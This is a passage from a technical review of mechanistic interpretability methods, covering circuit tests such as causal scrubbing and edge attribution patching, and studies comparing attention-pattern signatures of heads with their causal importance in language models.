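Now suppose that ablating head 5 as well leaves the difference at 1. The circuit then fails the test of *minimality*, which requires every member to contribute, and the researchers should try dropping head 5. (They would first check that head 5 isn't standing in reserve for another member.)

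A further criterion, *completeness*, is that the circuit leaves nothing out. Ablating head 3 in the intact network lowered "heron" to 5, which lowered the difference to −2. If ablating head 3 in the isolated circuit lowers the difference to −3, something outside the circuit must have been compensating in the intact network, and the circuit is missing this backup.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al.) introduced these criteria and applied them to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. The circuit did reasonably well, but the tests also revealed gaps in the explanation.

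A circuit's faithfulness score depends on which connections researchers leave active during the test. Most studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this practice raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### Automated circuit discovery

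Testing components by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it. ACDC, short for automated circuit discovery, starts from the full graph of connections and uses activation patching to measure each one's effect on the output. It removes connections whose effect is below a threshold and continues until it has gone through the whole graph.

Edge attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effects instead of measuring them one at a time:

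estimated effect = (a_corrupt − a_clean) · ∂M/∂a

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates how much the behavior measure M would change if the activation passing along a connection changed. It multiplies the change in activation by the slope of M with respect to that activation. If the activation rises by 0.5 and the slope is −4, the estimated effect is a drop of 2 in M. Two forward runs and one backward run give estimates for every connection. The method treats the slope as constant over the whole change, but the slope often varies in a nonlinear network. A later version, EAP-IG, reduces the resulting error by averaging slopes at several points between the two inputs.

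Both methods search for causal importance and return a graph without labels. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' comparison, the manual procedure includes a stage for interpreting each component's role, while the automated one goes from scoring connections to selecting and evaluating a subgraph. An ACDC author, commenting on Redwood Research's post, described ACDC as a general pass that may help develop a hypothesis, whereas causal scrubbing mostly tests one. Different discovery methods can also return different graphs for the same behavior.

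### Interchange interventions

Testing a mechanism requires writing down the algorithm the network supposedly follows. In one of Redwood's examples, a network takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that activation A represents "the first number is greater than 3", activation B represents the same for the second number, and a later activation D combines the two.

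An interchange intervention makes the same change in the network and in the algorithm. For the input (1, 2, 7), the answer should be no. For (8, 0, 4), the first number is large enough, so A should represent "true". If we insert A from the second run into the first, the algorithm's answer changes to yes, so the network's should too. A network that gives the expected answers over many such pairs has passed a much more specific test than ablation, which would show only that A matters.

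Bayat Makou and colleagues trace the idea to the causal abstraction framework of Atticus Geiger and others, which treats activation patching as an intervention of this kind. The result still depends on the inputs tested. If the first number in each test input is greater than 3 exactly when it is even, an activation that detects even numbers will pass a test for detecting numbers greater than 3.

### Causal scrubbing

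Causal scrubbing starts from the same kind of hypothesis and makes only swaps that should leave the behavior *unchanged*. On the hypothesis above, two kinds are permissible:

- The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both make A true, so either one's value of A can replace the other's.
- A depends on the first number alone, so the second and third numbers that feed into it can come from any input at all.

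The method works backward from the output and makes every permitted swap at once, with substitutes chosen at random. A single run may therefore combine activations from dozens of inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the scrambled network should perform about as well as the original. If the hypothesis leaves out information that the network uses, the swaps destroy that information and performance falls.

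Redwood Research lists several reasons why passing causal scrubbing doesn't prove a hypothesis. The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it can't test a swap for which the data contains no suitable input. A hypothesis can also score too well by ignoring components that *reduce* performance on the chosen task. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* adds that, because the score is an average, a false hypothesis can pass if the swaps increase the loss in some cases and decrease it in others. Looking at the worst permitted swap would prevent these changes from canceling out.

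### Scrubbing the induction heads

Redwood Research applied the method to a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. The team identified two induction heads and a previous-token head by their attention patterns, which is a behavioral criterion. They then tested the model on web text that ended in tokens after which induction often helps. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they replaced the induction heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text. The percentages below are shares of that 0.053 difference.

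The first hypothesis was a strict version of the three-step account from 2021, in which the query depends only on the current token, the key only on the previous-token head and the copied value only on the attended token's embedding. Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90 percent of the difference, the claim about keys 79 percent and the claim about queries 51 percent. Tested together, they recovered 35 percent. The team then allowed for more and more of what the first layer does:

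| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Simple three-step account | 35% |
| Adds the first-layer heads' average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Treats three first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token as if they attended to the token itself | 86% |
| Allows for some contexts in which the previous-token head attends elsewhere | 89% |

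The loss is about 0.194 under the simple account and about 0.166 after the last refinement. The results also show that the heads do copy the token they attend to. The main error in the simple account is the assumption that attention depends only on comparing one token with another, when the comparison uses more context.

A hypothesis that recovers a higher percentage isn't always a better explanation. One version recovered 91 percent by leaving several first-layer heads entirely unscrubbed, and the team then looked for a more specific one. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that everything in the network matters explains nothing, yet it recovers 100 percent because it permits no swaps.

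### How to read the percentage

A few months later, one of the researchers said their biggest regret was having thought they could interpret these scores: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 95 percent would have made the explanation seem basically correct, but a score of 20 or 50 percent could mean either that it was mostly right with small omissions or that it was too incomplete to be useful.

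The percentage is hard to interpret partly because researchers choose its zero point. For the induction heads, 0 percent was the loss after resampling those heads. In a second experiment, on a small model that judges whether parentheses balance, it was the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the model's confident answers, which is worse than having no information. The most detailed hypothesis recovered 72 percent on this scale, with a loss of 1.22. Always predicting the base rate, a 26 percent chance that the parentheses balance, would have given a lower loss, 0.57. *Causal scrubbing* warns in its appendix that the percentage can fall below 0 or exceed 100, and that it is more useful for comparing hypotheses than as a literal fraction.

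Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda welcomed the method but worried that it set the bar for a legitimate circuit too high. He returned to the question in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a dialogue in which one participant denied that induction heads exist, if the term means heads that the induction hypothesis explains well. The skeptics wanted explanations to recover about 99 percent of performance. They argued that even GPT-2 small achieves most of GPT-4's performance when measured from a crude baseline, so an explanation could recover 90 percent and omit everything that makes the larger model capable. They roughly estimated that recovering less than 98 percent would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5.

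Defenders replied that an explanation can capture something important without being complete, and that ablations themselves cause damage. Resampling, for example, may introduce odd information or separate two heads whose outputs normally cancel. Skeptics asked why anyone should blame the ablation when the explanation might be wrong. One test would be to retrain the rest of the network around the explanation and see whether the missing performance returns. Few explanations would meet the stricter standard. In a comment on Greenblatt and colleagues' dialogue, Rohin Shah wrote that meaningfully sparse circuits don't reach 99 percent even for pieces of behavior.

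The 35 percent figure does show that the induction heads in this model use information that the textbook account omits, and that the omission is large. This doesn't mean "induction" is the wrong name for what they do, since the refined versions are still accounts of induction. Buck Shlegeris, another of the method's developers, was more pessimistic. He later wrote that the work's main contribution was its negative results, which led Redwood to abandon interpretability research within months.

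### From "negative head" to copy suppression

The best-known attempt to explain what one head does across all of a model's ordinary text concerns head 10.7 of GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had first named it a negative name mover head for its effect on a single task, where it lowered the logit of "Ruth" on sentences that should end with "Ruth". This observation was accurate but did not explain why training would produce a head that lowers the logit of the right answer.

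*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that head 10.7 has a more general function. Earlier layers often predict that a word already in the text will come next, such as a second "love" after "All's fair in love and". The head detects this prediction, attends back to the first "love" and lowers the word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In the sentence about Ruth, the prediction it suppresses happens to be correct.

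They started with behavior. They sampled from the 5 percent of predictions where the head helped most, which accounted for half of its benefit, and 80 percent of the sample fit this description. Next, they looked at the weights:

- *Output.* For 84.7 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes the token itself one of the ten that the head suppresses most.
- *Attention.* When the query represents a prediction of some token, the best-matching key belongs to that same token in 95.7 percent of cases.

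GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, so the second result might only show that the head matches identical tokens. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with queries that represented the current token instead of a predicted one. The match was much weaker, as it should be if their account is correct.

They then removed everything from the head except copy suppression. At each position, they kept its output only from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly, and from that output they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages and calculated

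effect explained = 1 − D_stripped / D_ablated

where D is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predicted probabilities move from the original. D_stripped is for the reduced head, and D_ablated is for ablating the head's direct effect on the output completely. The reduced head preserved 76.9 percent of the effect, and 88.1 percent in the cases where ablating the head mattered most. This figure excludes the head's influence through later components, although path ablations showed that most of its effect on the loss is direct.

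The account also predicted how head 10.7 would behave outside the task for which it was first named. On repeated random tokens, a head that suppresses copying should oppose the induction heads, and 10.7 did so more strongly than any other head in the model. The account also helps explain why ablation can understate a component's importance. When the researchers ablated the name mover heads, which normally promote "Ruth", later heads made up for part of the loss. Head 10.7 and a similar head accounted for 39 percent of this compensation because they suppressed less when there was less of a prediction to suppress.

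The score of 76.9 percent is less distinctive than it appears, because the two halves of the procedure also preserved more than half of the effects of many other late heads. No other head scored higher than head 10.7, however. When the effect is measured by the absolute change in loss on each prediction, the reduced head preserved only 45 percent of it.

The account is weakest at explaining when the head acts. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the head's attention using only the part of each query that represents the predicted token. This preserved 25 percent of the effect. Including related words, such as plurals, and fitting two parameters for each token in the vocabulary raised the figure to 61 percent. The rest of the query evidently also affects where the head attends, but they did not know what it represents.

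## How often do the two criteria select different components?

Most of the heads that rank highest on an observable signature do not rank highest on a causal test. In the studies that have counted the overlap, lists of roughly the top 2 percent of a model's heads by each criterion share between none and a fifth of their members. Most of these studies compare a signature of one function with causal importance for another, so a head that appears on only one list may still deserve its label. Removing heads selected by their signature often does impair the behavior.

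*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts a similar argument from 2019 over whether attention explains a model's decisions. Early studies had treated heavy attention to a word as a sign that the word mattered. Jain and Wallace then showed that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found only a weak correlation between a token's attention and other measures of its importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter responded by separating plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reaches its output. That dispute was mostly about which tokens matter, but Michel and colleagues asked the same question about heads and found that those with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the ones whose removal did the most damage.

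### How much two rankings overlap

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) made the fullest comparison so far in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They scored every attention head in 12 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, in two ways. The first was a behavioral induction score, a version of the prefix-matching score measured on 50 random tokens that the model reads twice.

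The second score picks out *function-vector heads*, whose average output can make a model perform a task that its prompt no longer demonstrates. This is a causal criterion, and it takes three steps:

1. Give the model prompts with ten examples of a task, such as "early: late" and "tall: short" for opposites, followed by a question such as "empty:". Average the head's output over many such prompts.
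2. Shuffle the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Insert the average output into the run on the shuffled prompt, and measure how much the probability of the right answer, "full", goes up.

If the probability rises from 0.04 to 0.19, for example, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. A head that only copies particular words should score low, because averaging over many prompts removes most of what is specific to each prompt, including its particular words, and leaves mainly what the prompts have in common.

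Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2 percent of heads on each score. The two lists had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and shared 5 to 15 percent of their heads in the other five. In the smallest models, zero overlap is weak evidence that the scores select different heads, because the lists are so short. The 70-million-parameter model has only 48 heads, so each list contains one head. In a model with 1,024 heads, each list has about 20, so a 5 percent overlap is one shared head.

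If two rankings of N heads are unrelated, their top K heads will have K²/N heads in common on average. For the top 20 of 1,024 heads, this is about 0.4, so even one to three shared heads are more than chance would usually produce.

The two scores are correlated. In most of the models, the top function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads were about as high on the function-vector score. A typical function-vector head therefore falls below a cutoff at the 98th percentile for induction, but many of the same heads would count as both if the cutoff were at the 90th.

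The overlap may also depend on the stage of training. Yin and Steinhardt tracked the heads of seven Pythia models through training and found that many eventual function-vector heads start out with high induction scores, which then decline as their function-vector scores rise. They never saw the reverse. These heads may switch from induction to the function-vector mechanism, or they may come to perform both, with their attention spread more thinly. Yin and Steinhardt lean toward the first explanation but regard it as a conjecture.

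Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, used a different behavioral signature and found a similar combination of low overlap and correlation. They gave four models prompts demonstrating seven concepts, such as opposites and plurals, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. Their behavioral score is high if a head's outputs are similar for prompts that share a concept, whatever the format. Their causal score is similar to Yin and Steinhardt's function-vector score.

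| Model | Shared heads in the top 20 | Shared heads in the top 100 | Expected by chance in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The last column gives the overlap expected by chance, K²/N, where N is the model's number of heads. The two top-100 lists share three to seven times as many heads as chance would produce, but at least 61 of the 100 heads on each list are missing from the other. The rankings are not independent, although the two sets are largely distinct, as Opiełka and colleagues emphasize.

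They also considered whether patching had missed the format-invariant heads because they had patched only between prompts of the same format. When they patched activations from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones, they found the same function-vector heads as before.

The format-invariant heads still had some causal influence. In another experiment, the researchers averaged each head's output over prompts about opposites, summed the averages within each set of heads, and added the sum to Llama 3.1 70B while it read a prompt that mixed opposites with translations into French. For the word "salty", the model originally gave "sweet" a probability of 2 percent. When the outputs came from multiple-choice prompts, adding the format-invariant heads' sum raised that probability by 35 percentage points. Adding the function-vector heads' sum mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket,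 which carried over from the multiple-choice format. A low rank on one causal test is therefore weak evidence that a head has no causal role.

### Which heads does few-shot learning need?

The correlation between induction and function-vector scores matters because it can lead researchers to credit the wrong property of a head. Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from two models and tested few-shot learning, the ability to perform a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. In one task, the model had to recognize letter sequences that repeat a pair, such as "X H X H". With ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3 percent of the time. Removing the top 1 percent of heads, about ten of them, reduced its accuracy to 59.7 percent, where guessing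 would give 50 percent. Removing as many random heads from the same layers reduced accuracy only to 85.9 percent. Crosbie and Shutova concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of in-context learning.

Yin and Steinhardt at first got a similar result in their models, where removing the top induction heads did more harm than removing random ones. But some of those heads also had high function-vector scores, and the more heads they removed, the more the top induction heads and top function-vector heads overlapped. They therefore introduced ablation "with exclusion", in which they went down the induction ranking and skipped any head in the top 2 percent for function vectors. If the ranking begins P, Q, R, S, T, and only Q and R are in that top 2 percent, ordinary ablation of three heads removes P, Q and R, while ablation with exclusion removes P, S and T. When removing function-vector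 heads, they likewise skipped any head in the top 2 percent for induction.

In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also function-vector heads hurt performance about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads that were not also induction heads still hurt performance severely. This difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

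Removing heads with high prefix-matching scores does harm few-shot learning, as Crosbie and Shutova measured, but the harm may come mostly from heads that rank high on both scores, and from what those heads do besides induction.

Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of metric explains most of the conflict with earlier research. Olsson and colleagues had measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. On that measure, the result reverses in models above 345 million parameters, where removing induction heads does more harm than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrinks as models grow. The choice of metric can't explain the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy. The correlation between the scores is the more likely reason.

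Yin and Steinhardt's comparison used few-shot accuracy, which favored function-vector heads because the function-vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot tasks. The heads had this advantage even though they were selected and evaluated on different tasks, but it doesn't explain why the remaining induction heads mattered no more than random ones. Yin and Steinhardt also didn't test Crosbie and Shutova's two models or their letter patterns, where the labels were the arbitrary words "Foo" and "Bar" and copying may matter more.

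As further evidence for induction, Crosbie and Shutova blocked only the heads' attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. On the repeated-pair task this reduced accuracy to 65.3 percent, nearly as low as removing the heads entirely. But the blocked tokens included the labels of the earlier examples, and function-vector heads seem to attend to those labels too. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* that these heads mainly attend to the last item of each example. Blocking that attention would disable either mechanism, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Crosbie and Shutova describe prefix matching as a proxy and say that identifying a true induction head requires mechanistic verification.

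Yang and colleagues compared causal and behavioral scores in a larger model, Llama-3-70B. The model had to continue patterns of arbitrary words, such as "lamp moss lamp", where the first and third words match. They patched activations between prompts in which the same word played different roles, to find heads that predict the next role in the pattern instead of the next word. The resulting causal score had a correlation of 0.13 with prefix matching and 0.82 with the function-vector score, which is also causal. The gap between these correlations probably comes partly from the tasks, because they measured both causal scores on the word patterns but measured prefix matching on repeated random tokens.

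### When a signature hardly predicts an effect

A signature can look relevant to a task and still be a poor predictor of which heads the task needs. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) used recordings of brain activity from people solving pattern puzzles such as AAABAAA, where the missing last symbol is B. They gave text versions of the puzzles to 17 models and scored each head in two ways. The brain score is high if patterns that produce similar outputs from the head also produce similar brain activity. The patching score measures how much inserting the head's output into the model's run on a scrambled prompt raises the probability of the right answer.

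The rankings of heads by patching score and by brain score were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.017 and a highest value of 0.077 in any model. The brain-like heads still contributed to accuracy. The researchers removed heads in order of each score and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing random heads. Removal by patching score reduced accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than random removal, with the largest gap after 12.5 percent of the heads were gone. For the brain score, the largest gap was 12.8 points, after 24.5 percent. Averaged over the first 30 percent of heads removed, removal by brain score reduced accuracy more than random removal in 15 of the 17 models.

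A head's attention pattern can be a misleading guide to its importance. One group of brain-like heads, called "novelty heads", attends to the symbol that occurs only once in the puzzle. Pinier and colleagues caution that the name describes where the heads attend and does not establish what they compute. In both of the patterns the paper gives, AAABAAA and ABABCDC, this symbol is also the answer, so a criterion like "attends to the answer" would favor these heads. But when the researchers removed the 800 of Llama 3.1 70B's 5,120 heads that best fit this profile, accuracy fell only from 71.5 to 63.5 percent. Removing 800 random heads typically reduced it to below 50 percent. The random sets matched the novelty heads in number but may have included more heads from the early layers, which affect everything downstream, and this could account for some of the difference.

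Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, compared two kinds of evidence at a finer scale. They gave five models a record containing a website and its IP address, and asked for one or the other. Their ranking of heads doesn't use attention weights at all. It relies on ablation and patching, and then leaves out heads that also respond to unrelated questions. Within the remaining heads, they ranked single dimensions of the output, which they call neurons, by two criteria:

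- The causal ranking measures how much the right answer loses in log probability when they set the neuron to zero.
- The correlational ranking measures how well the neuron's activation distinguishes prompts about network records from ordinary ones. It involves no intervention.

The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one of the five models. In three others, the top neurons were different but in the same head. Only one head had passed the screening in one of those three models, so both top neurons had to be in that head. In the fifth model, the top neurons were in different heads.

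Ranking first on the causal test also did not make a neuron a reliable signal. In Qwen3.5-9B, a detector based on the top causal neuron separated network prompts from others perfectly on held-out data, but it scored only 0.285 on independent records, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector based on whole heads still worked perfectly on the independent records.

Kadir and colleagues' results also provide a baseline for judging the other overlaps, because they used two causal methods to find important heads. One tested heads individually and kept 20. The other built a group of at most ten by repeatedly adding whichever head did the most further damage. The lists shared only three to five heads, giving a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by all heads on either list) of 0.12 to 0.20, where the maximum possible for lists of these sizes is 0.5. Since two causal methods can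 differ this much, we can't attribute every difference between a behavioral and a causal ranking to the kind of evidence.

### When ablation supports the signature

Retrieval heads offer good evidence that a signature can find heads that matter. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for retrieval heads in vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They hid a fact or picture in a long document and measured how much each head attended from the question to the hidden evidence. To correct for heads that attend to certain positions whatever the question is, they repeated the measurement with the question replaced by "N/A" and subtracted this second score from the first. They then disabled the top 5 percent of heads (58 in Qwen3-VL-8B).

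| Test | Intact model | Without retrieval heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about long documents | 48.2% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| Questions about slides | 71.2% | 8.9% | 52.6% |

Li and colleagues identified the heads using an artificial search task, but removing them also hurt performance on realistic documents. Removing control heads from the same layers also did less damage. Performance still dropped substantially when they blocked only the selected heads' paths from the evidence to the question and answer. This is better evidence that the heads retrieve information than removal alone, because it targets the specific information they supposedly carry. But these tests were run mainly on one model.

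Their results also show that a low overlap need not matter much in practice, because two different lists can each contain enough of the important heads that disabling either one breaks the behavior. For image retrieval, the top heads in 8,000-token and 128,000-token documents overlapped by only 60 percent on average across six models. Yet disabling the heads found in short documents reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's image retrieval to zero in documents of more than 100,000 tokens.

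Induction heads have passed a similar test. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, selected heads that pay at least 50 times as much attention to the induction target as even attention would give it. Removing three or four such heads eliminated nearly all correct induction on random tokens in three models with about a billion active parameters:

| Model | Intact | Without induction heads | Without random heads from the same layers |
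|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

The models did poorly on this test to begin with. OLMo's correct answers fell from 20 to one out of 2,000 sequences. The OLMoE result is also less specific, because removing random heads did most of the same damage.

A smaller model with 124 million parameters gives clearer evidence about individual heads. Xu removed six heads from this model, one at a time, starting from 16.1 percent. Removing any of the three heads with an induction attention pattern lowered that figure by 5 to 10 percentage points, while removing any of the three that attend to the previous token lowered it by at most one.

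The same study also shows that the two criteria can select different components without either being wrong. Removing the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads together reduced induction to zero or nearly zero in all three billion-parameter models. In Pythia 1B, none of these heads were among the selected induction heads. The three-step account predicts this result because previous-token heads supply the information that induction heads search for. A causal criterion based on removal selects both kinds of head, while the induction signature selects only the induction heads.

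These experiments show that the selected heads matter as a set, but not that each head does. Many of the 58 retrieval heads could be like head 8 in the code word example, which attended to the right place but had no effect on the answer. The experiments also don't show that the set contains the most important heads, which would require ranking every head by its causal effect as well.

### Scoring one function by both criteria

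The overlap counts don't measure how often heads are mislabeled, because the two criteria concern different functions. Yin and Steinhardt's induction score concerns repeated random tokens, and their function-vector score concerns tasks such as finding opposites. A head can be excellent at the first and useless for the second without being mislabeled. Opiełka and colleagues similarly compared representing a concept with producing an answer, and Pinier and colleagues compared resemblance to brain activity with solving a puzzle.

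To estimate how often labels are wrong, researchers would have to score every head for one function by both its signature and its causal effect, and repeat this across many models. No published study appears to have done so. Olsson and colleagues came close when they removed individual heads from small models and compared the damage with how well each head fit the induction signature. But they measured the damage to in-context learning in general, not to the models' ability to continue repeated sequences.

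The nearest study is *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), a companion to the induction paper. It covers four tasks in the same three billion-parameter models. One task uses sentences like the one about Ruth and Omar, which should end with "Ruth". Xu removed the five heads that best fit the attention pattern of a name mover, which attends to "Ruth" from the end of the sentence. Xu also selected heads that attend to "Omar", as S-inhibition heads do. Other selections used patterns suited to completing a range of years such as "from 1732 to 17" with a later year, and to continuing a series such as the days of the week.

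The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing the selected heads. The figure in parentheses is the average change after removing random heads from the same layers.

| Selected attention pattern | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the right name | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| Toward the repeated name | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |
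| Specific to completing the years | −69 (0.0) | −1 (0.0) | −5 (0.0) |
| Toward the current token, for series | −38 (−21.0) | −81 (−57.5) | −2 (−21.3) |

In four of the 12 cases, the selected heads did much more damage than random ones, well beyond the variation among ten random draws. These cases were the years in Pythia, the repeated name in Pythia and OLMo, and the right name in OLMoE. The effects were small for the years in the other two models. In the remaining six cases, the selected heads did no more damage than random heads, or the difference was within or close to the normal variation. Heads with the same attention pattern were therefore important in one model but not in another.

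This result still doesn't establish a rate of mislabeling. It covers three models and a few selections of heads, and Xu tested the heads in groups without checking whether each one was labeled correctly. The result also depends on the measure used. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name left accuracy unchanged but reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95 logits.

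Some of the apparently unimportant heads may also be backups. In Pythia, removing the heads that attend to the right name raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing those that attend to the repeated name lowered it by 33. Removing both groups lowered it by 53 points and made the model assign a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one. The additional 20-point drop suggests that the first group contributes when the second is missing.

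### The comparisons side by side

"Not counted" means that the researchers selected heads by a signature and tested the effect of removing them, but did not compare the selection with a causal ranking of all heads.

| Study | Models | Rankings or selection | Cutoff | Overlap or correlation | Result of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Steinhardt | 12 | Induction attention; function-vector patching | Top 2% | None in 7 models, 5–15% in 5 | With exclusion, induction heads matter about as much as random heads above 1B parameters; function-vector heads matter far more |
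| Opiełka and colleagues | 4 | Similar outputs across formats; function-vector patching | Top 20; top 100 | 0–4 heads; 6–39 heads | Outputs of both sets can steer answers |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 | Prefix matching; patching of roles in a pattern | All heads | Correlation 0.13 | Removing the top causal heads quickly eliminates the right answer |
| Pinier and colleagues | 17 | Similarity to brain activity; patching | All heads | Average correlation 0.017 | Worst loss beyond random: 12.8 points by brain score, 42.6 by patching score |
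| Kadir and colleagues | 5 | Neurons by information about the prompt; neurons by ablation | Top neuron | Same neuron in 1 model | The whole-head detector transfers to new data better than the single-neuron one in every model |
| Crosbie and Shutova | 2 | Prefix matching | Top 1% and 3% | Not counted | Few-shot accuracy falls by up to 32 points at 1% |
| Li and colleagues | 6, with removal mainly in 1 | Attention from question to evidence | Top 5% | Not counted | Accuracy on documents falls from 48.2% to 5.7% |
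| Xu, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* | 3 at the billion-parameter scale | Induction attention | 50 times even attention | Not counted | Induction nearly disappears; the contrast with random heads is weak in OLMoE |
| Xu, *Pattern Selectivity* | 3 | Attention patterns suited to each task | Mostly top 5 heads | Not counted | Large, specific damage in 4 of the 12 cases above |

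## Why do signature and causal role come apart?

A head can show the right signature and still have no measurable effect when researchers remove it. Sometimes the signature is misleading because the head attends to the right place but writes nothing useful, or because the network doesn't depend on what it writes. In other cases the ablation is misleading because other components make up for the loss. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a single ablation.

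### Reading is not writing

Retrieval heads got their name from a test of literal copying. Wenhao Wu and colleagues hid a short passage, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and asked the model a question that the needle answers. A head gets credit for a token the model generates if the position it attends to most is inside the needle and holds that same token. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, write the resulting score as

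retrieval score = (1/|T|) · Σ |g ∩ k| / |k|

where T is the set of tests, k is the needle's tokens and g is the tokens for which the head got credit in a given test. A head that gets credit for 7 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.7 on that test. Researchers then choose a cutoff, which Ma and Okazaki set at 0.1 for Llama 3.1 and 0.05 for Qwen3 and Olmo 3.

This rule considers only where the head reads. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, object that models often answer with a different word from the one a head is reading. In their example, a passage connects a person named Yuki with the Eiffel Tower. A model asked for the landmark can copy "Eiffel Tower", but when the answer is "Yuki", the head that supplies the name may be attending to "Eiffel Tower". The rule then gives that head no credit because the tokens differ.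 On NoLiMa, a benchmark of questions that require this kind of inference, the best head's retrieval score was 0.03, compared with 0.97 on literal copying.

Gema and colleagues score what each head writes instead. For an answer token y and an earlier position j, the head's direct contribution to the answer's logit is

φⱼ = u_y · (Aⱼ W_O vⱼ)

Here Aⱼ is the attention to position j, vⱼ is the information the head reads there (W_V xⱼ in the earlier notation), and u_y is the row of the unembedding matrix for y. In the paper's illustration, head A places 0.30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", so its φ is about 0. Head B places only 0.08 of its attention there but has a φ of 1.3, so ranking by φ selects B even though ranking by attention selects A.

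Some heads raise the answer's logit wherever they attend, which isn't retrieval. The score therefore subtracts what an equally long stretch of the remaining text contributes:

score = Σ φⱼ (needle) − n/(N − n) · Σ φⱼ (elsewhere)

for a needle of n tokens in a text of N. Suppose a 12-token needle contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens together contribute 58.3. An average stretch of 12 tokens elsewhere contributes 12/2,988 × 58.3, or 0.23, so the head scores 4.47. The final score is an average over the answer tokens in trials that the model got right.

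To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues replaced the queries of selected heads with average queries, so that the question no longer affected where those heads attended. The table shows how well Qwen3-8B's answers then matched the correct ones on 800 new trials, measured by ROUGE-L, which scores text overlap.

| The 50 heads ablated | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Highest retrieval score on literal copying | 0.292 |
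| Highest retrieval score on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Highest attention contrast | 0.148 |
| Highest logit contribution | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The attention contrast, a control, uses the same formula with Aⱼ in place of φⱼ, so it contains no information about what the head writes. It still accounts for more than half of the improvement over the retrieval score on NoLiMa. This suggests that, on this model, much of the problem with the retrieval score was its matching rule rather than its reliance on attention.

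The benefit of measuring the head's output also varies between models. It was large in Qwen3-32B, where ablating the 50 heads chosen by logit contribution left a score of 0.077, compared with 0.346 for those chosen by attention contrast. The two rankings did about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The result reversed in Gemma-3-27B, where ablating the top 20 heads left 0.369 by logit contribution but only 0.118 by attention contrast, possibly because φ ignores what later layers do with a head's output. When the researchers added a learned correction for those layers, it closed much of the gap for large groups of heads but selected the very top heads less well. They conclude that the reversal has no clean explanation.

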